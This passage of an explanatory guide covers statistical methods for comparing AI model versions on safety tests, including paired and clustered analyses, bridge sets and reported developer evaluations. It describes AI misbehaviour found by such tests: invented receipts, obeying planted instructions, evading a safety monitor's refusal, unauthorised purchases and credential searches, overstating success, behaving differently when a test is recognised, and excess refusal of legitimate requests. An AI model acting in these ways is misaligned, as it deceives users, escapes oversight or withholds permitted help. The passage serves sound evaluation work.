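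Like the blackmail scenario, this kind of search shows that a failure is possible but not how often it occurs in deployment. Suppose an auditor gives the shop's assistant a return without a receipt, then tightens the deadline, removes the colleague who might have a copy and makes the customer angrier. On the 300th version, the assistant invents a receipt. If the auditor stops there, the failure rate is 1 in 300. If it runs that last version another thousand times and the assistant invents a receipt in 900 of them, the rate over the whole audit is 69%. Neither figure estimates how many of the shop's customers will get an invented receipt. An audit that finds no failures in $n$ attempts doesn't give a bound of $3/n$ either, since each attempt depends on the previous ones and none is a random draw from real use.

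OpenAI validates findings that expose a gap in its tests, then turns them into fixed tests that it uses to compare models and try out remedies. For the invented receipt, a tester should check that the assistant had an honest way to finish the task and that it repeats the failure in a second run of the same version. The tester can then save the task, files and simulated customer and use them to test every later version.

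If someone searches for a failure by tuning a scenario until one model fails, the scenario is likely to be harder for that model than for others, and a fixed test made from it keeps that bias. OpenAI built one test around a message board containing improper instructions and revised it repeatedly to draw out bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. If the designers revised the test mainly against Sol, part of that difference comes from the revisions. The difference is too large to dismiss, but a fairer comparison would include scenarios that auditors had tuned against Astra.

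### Dividing the work

In December 2026, OpenAI set out how it uses fixed tests, observation and auditing to measure different things:

| Method | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Tracking known failures from one model to the next | They cover only failures that someone has already thought of or found |
| Observation of training and real use | Finding failures that arise in a wide range of actual work | Changing workloads, missed failures and active safeguards distort the rates |
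| Auditor agents | Searching for rare or severe failures | The search gives no rate of failure in use |

The company tracks how often monitors flag misbehaviour during training and uses this rate to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It counts replayed conversations as a form of observation that makes models easier to compare, though inconsistent results from a simulated tool can still reveal that the work isn't real.

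The division makes sense because live use or an audit can reveal a new failure, and a fixed test can then catch it if it returns. But the methods don't fail independently, because all three rely on a person or a model to recognise misbehaviour. If graders and monitors both overlook a fault, all three could miss it.

Known failures are also harder to track when models recognise tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. That is possible, but the study of warnings found that models can also behave better in production than in a test they recognise. The GPT-6.2 models could therefore behave better or worse in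 use than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI would need evidence from real work to find out which.

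## How to compare two versions of a model

When a developer calls a model "safer than its predecessor", the claim means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. Anthropic made this point in recommendations on safety evaluation, which Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* dates to 13 November 2026. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company gives priority to defining what to measure before testing, checking automated judges against people, and reporting uncertainty so that readers can distinguish an improvement from noise. Anthropic also warns that minor choices, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, can change a result.

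Comparing two versions of a model is in one way easier than measuring either alone, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. However, it is difficult to make sure that errors affect both equally.

### What to hold fixed

Suppose the furniture shop wants to replace version 1 of its assistant with version 2 and has extended its stored set to 1,000 emails. Any difference between the two tests other than the model could explain a difference in the scores.

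| Condition | What to hold fixed, or report if it changed |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The exact payloads or scenarios, and whether either version may have seen them in training |
| Attempts | The number per payload, and the rule that turns several verdicts into one |
| Judge | Its version, instructions and settings, and its error rates on each version's responses |
| Harness | The surrounding software, the simulated users and the limits on steps and time |
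| Tools | The tools the model can use and what they return |
| Reasoning settings | The effort requested and the amount of reasoning that resulted |
| System prompt | The full text, or a statement that there was none |
| External safeguards | Filters, monitors and approval steps that can block what the model tries to do |
| Model version | The exact snapshot of each model and the date of the test |

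The system prompt can change the measured improvement between two versions. OpenAI tested models on office tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to ask the user before it acts. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. With the policy, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, so the gap fell from about 15 percentage points to 5. Customers get the policy by default, so the smaller gap is the one that matters to them.

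The best test setting depends on whether the claim is about a model or a product. Anthropic runs its self-harm tests without Claude's system prompt to get a clearer view of the model's own tendencies. In separate guidance on good evaluations, Anthropic advises against testing through the API when the claim is about a consumer chatbot.

External safeguards can make a single model look like two different models. thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. If the two scored differently on requests for malicious code, the difference would come from the safeguards.

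Reasoning settings are hard to match because "maximum effort" may produce far more reasoning in one version than in another. OpenAI therefore plotted GPT-5.6's results at several effort levels instead of giving one score, so readers can check whether one version does better at every level or only at the highest.

The older model's snapshot matters too, because developers keep updating models after release. OpenAI warns that its comparison values for older models may come from later versions and differ from the values published at launch. Testing a current snapshot is reasonable, but the shop may still be using the original one.

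The tester should also choose which older version to compare against before seeing any results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol on a benchmark of professional work and with GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of everyday tasks. Each comparison may be useful, but they can't be combined into one measure of progress. In a safety report, a developer who chose after seeing the results could pick whichever older version made the new model look best.

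### When the judge or the harness has changed

Often the tester can't hold everything fixed, because the software has changed since the old test. If only the judge has changed, the tester can run the new judge on the old version's stored responses. Suppose the old judge counted 60 failures for version 1 and the new judge counts 48 for version 2. If the new judge counts 45 failures in version 1's stored responses, the apparent improvement came from the change of judge, and version 2 may be slightly worse.

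This takes few resources, but it works only if the team kept complete records, including tool calls and any reasoning the judge reads. The new judge may also make different mistakes on the two versions, so people still have to check a sample of records from each.

Re-grading doesn't help when the harness has changed, because version 1 might have acted differently in the new one. The tester has to run the old model again. Suppose the old harness stopped the assistant after 20 steps and the new one allows 200. Version 1 failed 6% of the time in the old harness, and version 2 fails 7% of the time in the new one. When the shop runs version 1 in the new harness, it fails 9% of the time. The total change then splits into two parts:

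$$\underbrace{7\%-6\%}_{\text{published change}} = \underbrace{(7\%-9\%)}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{(9\%-6\%)}_{\text{harness}}$$

The new model is two points better, although it looks one point worse in the published figures. Running version 2 in the old harness as well would show whether the improvement depends on the harness, as the improvement in OpenAI's tests depended on the confirmation policy. Developers sometimes withdraw old models, so a tester who expects to need this comparison should run it while both versions are available.

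### A paired comparison

Now suppose the shop has matched all the conditions and sends each of the 1,000 emails once to each version. Version 1 fails on 60 and version 2 on 40. Because both versions received the same emails, the shop can line up the results:

| | Version 2 fails | Version 2 resists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 fails | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Version 1 resists | 15 | 925 | 940 |
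| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the 50 emails on which the versions differ. If both versions were equally vulnerable to each email, about 25 of these should fall on each side. With $b=35$ failures only on version 1 and $c=15$ only on version 2, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{20^2}{50}=8.0$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.005. Two equally vulnerable versions would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 200 comparisons.

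A tester who ignored the pairing would treat the results as two unrelated samples and divide the difference in rates by its standard error:

$$z=\frac{0.06-0.04}{\sqrt{2\times 0.05\times 0.95/1000}}\approx 2.05$$

The p-value is then about 0.04. The data are the same, but this calculation allows for one version getting harder emails by chance, which the design rules out. Pairing also narrows the 95% confidence interval for the improvement from 0.1–3.9 to 0.6–3.4 percentage points.

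The benefit of pairing depends on the overlap, which here is the 25 emails that succeeded against both versions. If the 60 and the 40 had shared no emails, McNemar's statistic would have been 4.0, with a p-value of about 0.046, and pairing would not have helped.

The 15 failures unique to version 2 may be regressions, but some will be due to chance. An email that succeeds 10% of the time against either version has a 9% chance of failing against version 1 and succeeding against version 2. Sending each of the 15 emails to both versions another twenty times would show which ones version 2 handles worse.

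### Why variants of one payload count for less

These calculations assume that each email provides separate evidence. Fuzzers break that assumption because they produce many variants of the same seed. Suppose the shop's 1,000 emails consist of 50 seeds with 20 rewordings each. If version 2 has learned to resist one story, it will probably resist most of the rewordings too, and the tester will count one improvement up to 20 times.

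A *clustered* analysis treats the seed as the unit. For seed $g$, let $d_g$ be the number of variants on which only version 1 failed, minus the number on which only version 2 failed. The statistic becomes

$$\frac{\left(\sum_g d_g\right)^2}{\sum_g d_g^2}$$

If each of the 50 seeds produces one of the 50 disagreements, every $d_g$ is 1 or −1, the denominator is 50 and the statistic is still 8.0. Suppose instead that one seed, an email pretending to come from the shop's IT department, produces 18 of the 35 failures that only version 1 made, while the other 32 disagreements each come from a different seed. The denominator is then $18^2+32=356$, the statistic falls to 1.1, and the p-value rises to about 0.29.

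This p-value is only approximate when one seed accounts for most of the difference. A more reliable method is to repeatedly swap the two versions' results at random, keeping each seed's results together, and count how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Here that gives a p-value of about 0.43. Without the IT email, the split is 17 to 15, so the shop has learned that version 2 resists one story better, but almost nothing about the others. The LEST study described earlier needs the same care, because its 1,836 mutated requests came from 97 originals.

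Repeated runs of one behavioural scenario also belong in one group, as do messages from the same customer. Adding variants still helps measure how consistently a model resists a particular story, but the shop would need more seeds to show that version 2 resists attacks in general.

### Sample sizes for rare behaviour

Stored attacks succeed often enough for a thousand trials to be informative. Voluntary misbehaviour can be far rarer. Suppose version 1 leaks customer data in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary replies and version 2 in 2 of every 10,000. The shop wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% *power*) at the usual 5% significance level. For rare failures with rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent trials needed per version is roughly

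$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1+p_2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=7.85\times\frac{0.0003}{0.0001^2}\approx 235{,}000$$

At 2,000 replies a day, the shop would need almost four months of messages for each version. It would expect about 24 leaks from version 1 and 47 from version 2.

A smaller test can easily rank the versions wrongly. With 10,000 replies each, the shop would expect one leak from version 1 and two from version 2, and version 2 would look at least as safe in about 39% of such tests. Pairing is unlikely to help much, because it adds precision only when the same message produces a leak from both versions. That will almost never happen if leaks are rare even for the messages that cause them.

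A judge that misses failures further increases the number of trials needed. If it catches a share $t$ of failures on both versions and raises no false alarms, it multiplies both measured failure rates by $t$ and the required number of trials by $1/t$. With a judge that catches one leak in five, the comparison would need almost 1.2 million replies per version.

Testers can instead compare milder failures, which are more common. In OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged milder misbehaviour in 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and 13.62% of GPT-6 Astra's. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 630 independent tasks per version. Serious flags were so much rarer that detecting the observed difference takes about 30,000 tasks per version. Both kinds of flag were less common for GPT-6 Astra, but they won't necessarily fall together. A model could learn to stop overstating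 its success while still using credentials that nobody had authorised.

Rare failures also make it hard to show that a new version is no worse. If a test has 300 prompts per version and the failure rate rises from 2% to 4%, an unpaired comparison has only about a 30% chance of detecting the rise. "No significant regression" is therefore a weak claim unless the developer also gives the confidence interval, which shows how large an increase the data would still allow.

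### Changing the test without breaking the series

If the test stays fixed, a newer version can score differently merely because it recognises the test more often. OpenAI therefore wants its tests to become more realistic as models improve. But once the shop rewrites its scenarios, it can't compare version 2's new score with version 1's old one.

The usual way out is a *bridge*, a round of testing in which both versions face both the old and the new set. The shop can add a private *anchor set*, which resembles the old set but which it never publishes, changes or uses to tune the assistant. It should also include some fresh items in the new set that it wrote after both versions had finished training, so that neither could have learned them. Finally, it reports how often each version mentioned a test beside each failure rate. The results might look like this:

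| Test set | Version 1 fails | Version 2 fails | Version 1 mentions a test | Version 2 mentions a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scenarios | 8% | 3% | 20% | 70% |
| Private anchor | 8% | 5% | 20% | 70% |
| New, more realistic | 12% | 9% | 5% | 10% |

A shop that had run version 1 only on the old scenarios and version 2 only on the new ones would report that the failure rate rose from 8% to 9%. With the bridge, version 2 does better on every set, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Its failure rate is lower on the old scenarios than on the anchor set, as one would expect if it had learned some of the old items. The relative improvement is also smaller on the realistic set (25%) than on the anchor set (38%), possibly because version 2 recognises the older format. The realistic scenarios may also be harder, so the shop can't attribute the whole gap to recognition. The last row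 is still probably the best guide to ordinary use.

An anchor set also becomes less useful over time, even if it stays private, so the team should rarely run it and should keep it separate from the tests that developers use every day. Anthropic describes a similar division at Descript, a video-editing software company that runs one suite to benchmark quality and another to catch regressions.

OpenAI carried out part of such a bridge in September 2026. It had slightly updated five of its alignment tests and ran the updated versions on GPT-6 Astra as well as on newer models. One of the tests begins just after a safety monitor refuses an agent's request and measures how often the agent tries to get around the refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs on the original version and 7.3% on the updated one, while Astra never did on either. Sol's increase may reflect the changed test, a later snapshot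 of the model or chance. If OpenAI had compared a new model's score on the updated test with Sol's original 5%, the difference would have included that unexplained increase.

### How OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra meets many of the conditions listed above. The company ran the older and the newer model on the same tests, usually reported the reasoning effort, and stated where it had switched off external safeguards. It built two of its alignment tests after Astra had finished training, so the model could not have been trained on them. OpenAI also warns against comparing its figures with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

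Identical inputs don't always make a comparison fair, as the stored jailbreaks show. On attacks seeking high-risk biological help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time and Astra 97.3%. But OpenAI had told attacker models to produce prompts that got past earlier GPT models, so a low score for Sol was expected by design. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that hadn't contributed to the training data, which reduces the concern that Astra had been trained on similar attacks. The prompts could still have been suited to the older models' weaknesses. Astra also did better in a separate test where attackers could adapt to each model's answers. The direction of the change is therefore well supported, but the gap of more than 90 points mostly describes performance on attacks selected to get past Astra's predecessors.

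The replay of internal coding work, described earlier, gives stronger evidence about ordinary behaviour. Both models continued the same 54,218 tasks, and the monitor raised 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. We can't tell from the totals how many tasks were flagged for both models, but McNemar's statistic is smallest if none were. In that case it is $39^2/107$, or about 14.2, with a p-value of about 0.0002. Tasks from the same project are probably related, but clustering would have to inflate the variance almost fourfold to make the result non-significant.

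The same calculation gives weaker support to a similar claim about GPT-6 Sol. On 50,319 tasks, GPT-6 Sol received 42 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66. If no task was flagged for both models, the statistic is 5.3 and the p-value is about 0.02. Any overlap would make the statistic larger. With no overlap, a 40% inflation of the variance would make the result non-significant at the 5% level.

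OpenAI's monitor, which served as the judge, is the weakest part of the Astra comparison. It relied on the models' written reasoning, which was less revealing for Astra than for Sol. If both models misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have to be less than half as good at catching Astra to produce 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. That seems unlikely for overt acts such as deleting data, which OpenAI's tests suggest a monitor can usually catch from the actions alone, but it is more plausible for subtle deception.

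Astra also showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI found that Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in the tasks where neither model showed such signs. This check is useful, but it misses cases where a model recognised a test without saying so. Although Astra's total was lower, it received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

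A model can also fail less often because it refuses more requests. OpenAI reports results for harmless requests alongside harmful ones and notes that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher jailbreak scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse. According to GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, the later GPT-6.2 model for ChatGPT resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor but refuses legitimate requests slightly more often in tests with difficult prompts.

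### Anthropic's claim that two models are about equally safe

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of misaligned behaviour "comparably low" to that of Claude Opus 4.5, with increases in some kinds of misbehaviour. Naming the increases is good practice, because an overall rate could have hidden them. But a claim of similarity needs different evidence from a claim of improvement, because a small or insensitive test will often find no difference between two models even when there is one.

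Suppose the shop's two versions had each failed on 40 of the 1,000 emails, with 20 failures unique to each. The observed difference in failure rate would be zero, but the 95% confidence interval would run from a decrease of about 1.2 points to an increase of the same size. Version 2's true failure rate could plausibly be almost a third higher than version 1's. These results would justify calling the versions comparable if the shop could tolerate an increase of two points, but not if it could tolerate only half a point. The tester should set that limit before running the test.

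METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 and questioned the sensitivity of the company's alignment assessment. It saw a risk that the model's awareness of being evaluated had weakened the results, and it noted some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Low sensitivity matters more when claiming that two versions are similar than when claiming that one is an improvement, because missed failures make both versions' failure rates look low and therefore alike.

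In an earlier card, Anthropic addressed recognition more directly, through the suppression experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described above. Few developers publish such an experiment when comparing versions.

Outside evaluators can also test a different snapshot from the one released. thezvi notes that METR studied an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, which was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Such a result may be very informative about what the company uses internally, but it doesn't necessarily apply to the model customers get.

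### Comparing models from different developers

Comparing models from different companies adds problems that don't arise between two versions of one model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI published its results that August, covering instruction hierarchy (which instructions take priority when they conflict), jailbreaking, hallucination and scheming.

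A company's internal tests can be biased for or against its own models. The company may have trained its models to follow the exact priorities that its instruction-hierarchy test rewards, or it may have filled a test with cases that those models got wrong. An outsider can't easily tell which effect is larger, so it helps if two companies exchange tests and run both companies' models on both sets. If one model does better on both sets, bias in its developer's tests is a poor explanation. A lead only on its own developer's tests is much weaker evidence that the model is better.

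Scoring rules can also favour one company's policy on when a model should decline to answer. Suppose two models each get 100 difficult factual questions without a search tool. Model X answers 90 and gets 30 wrong, while model Y answers 30 and gets 9 wrong. Y's error rate is much lower than X's over all the questions (9% against 30%), but only slightly lower over the questions each model answered (30% against 33%). A single hallucination rate would not show that the models differ mainly in how often they decline to answer.

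Outside testers usually have less access than the developer. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research compared GPT-6 Astra's rate of evaluation awareness with GPT-5.5's because it couldn't see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. A company testing a rival's model may face the same limit, and it can't always match reasoning settings or external safeguards when the two products define them differently.

Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time it published its results. The exchange was therefore better suited to finding failures that a developer's own tests had missed than to deciding which company's models were safer.

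### What each claim needs

The further a claim about two versions goes beyond the test itself, the more of the kinds of validity evidence listed in *Measurement to Meaning* it needs. For the broadest claim about use, the shop could randomly assign customers to version 1 or version 2 for a few months. This would remove the effect of a changing workload but expose some customers to the worse version.

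| Claim about version 2 | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Resists these attacks better" | The same payloads, attempts and settings for both versions; a paired analysis clustered by seed; a judge that people have checked on both |
| "Resists attackers better" | All of that, plus new adaptive attacks on each version by equally skilled teams with equal time |
| "Is safer without being less useful" | A lower failure rate on harmful requests and no meaningful rise in refusals of similar harmless ones |
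| "Misbehaves less in these scenarios" | The same scenarios and harness, an honest way to finish each task, and rates of evaluation awareness for both versions |
| "Misbehaves less in use" | Replays of the same recent conversations with both versions, then live rates from randomly assigned users or similar workloads |
| "Has fewer rare, severe failures" | Enough independent trials for the expected rates, or a sample weighted towards known risks, with an estimate of what the judge misses |
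| "Is as safe as version 1" | A confidence interval that excludes any increase larger than a limit set in advance |
| "Is safer than another company's model" | Tests from more than one developer, matched access and safeguards, and separate figures for refusals and errors |
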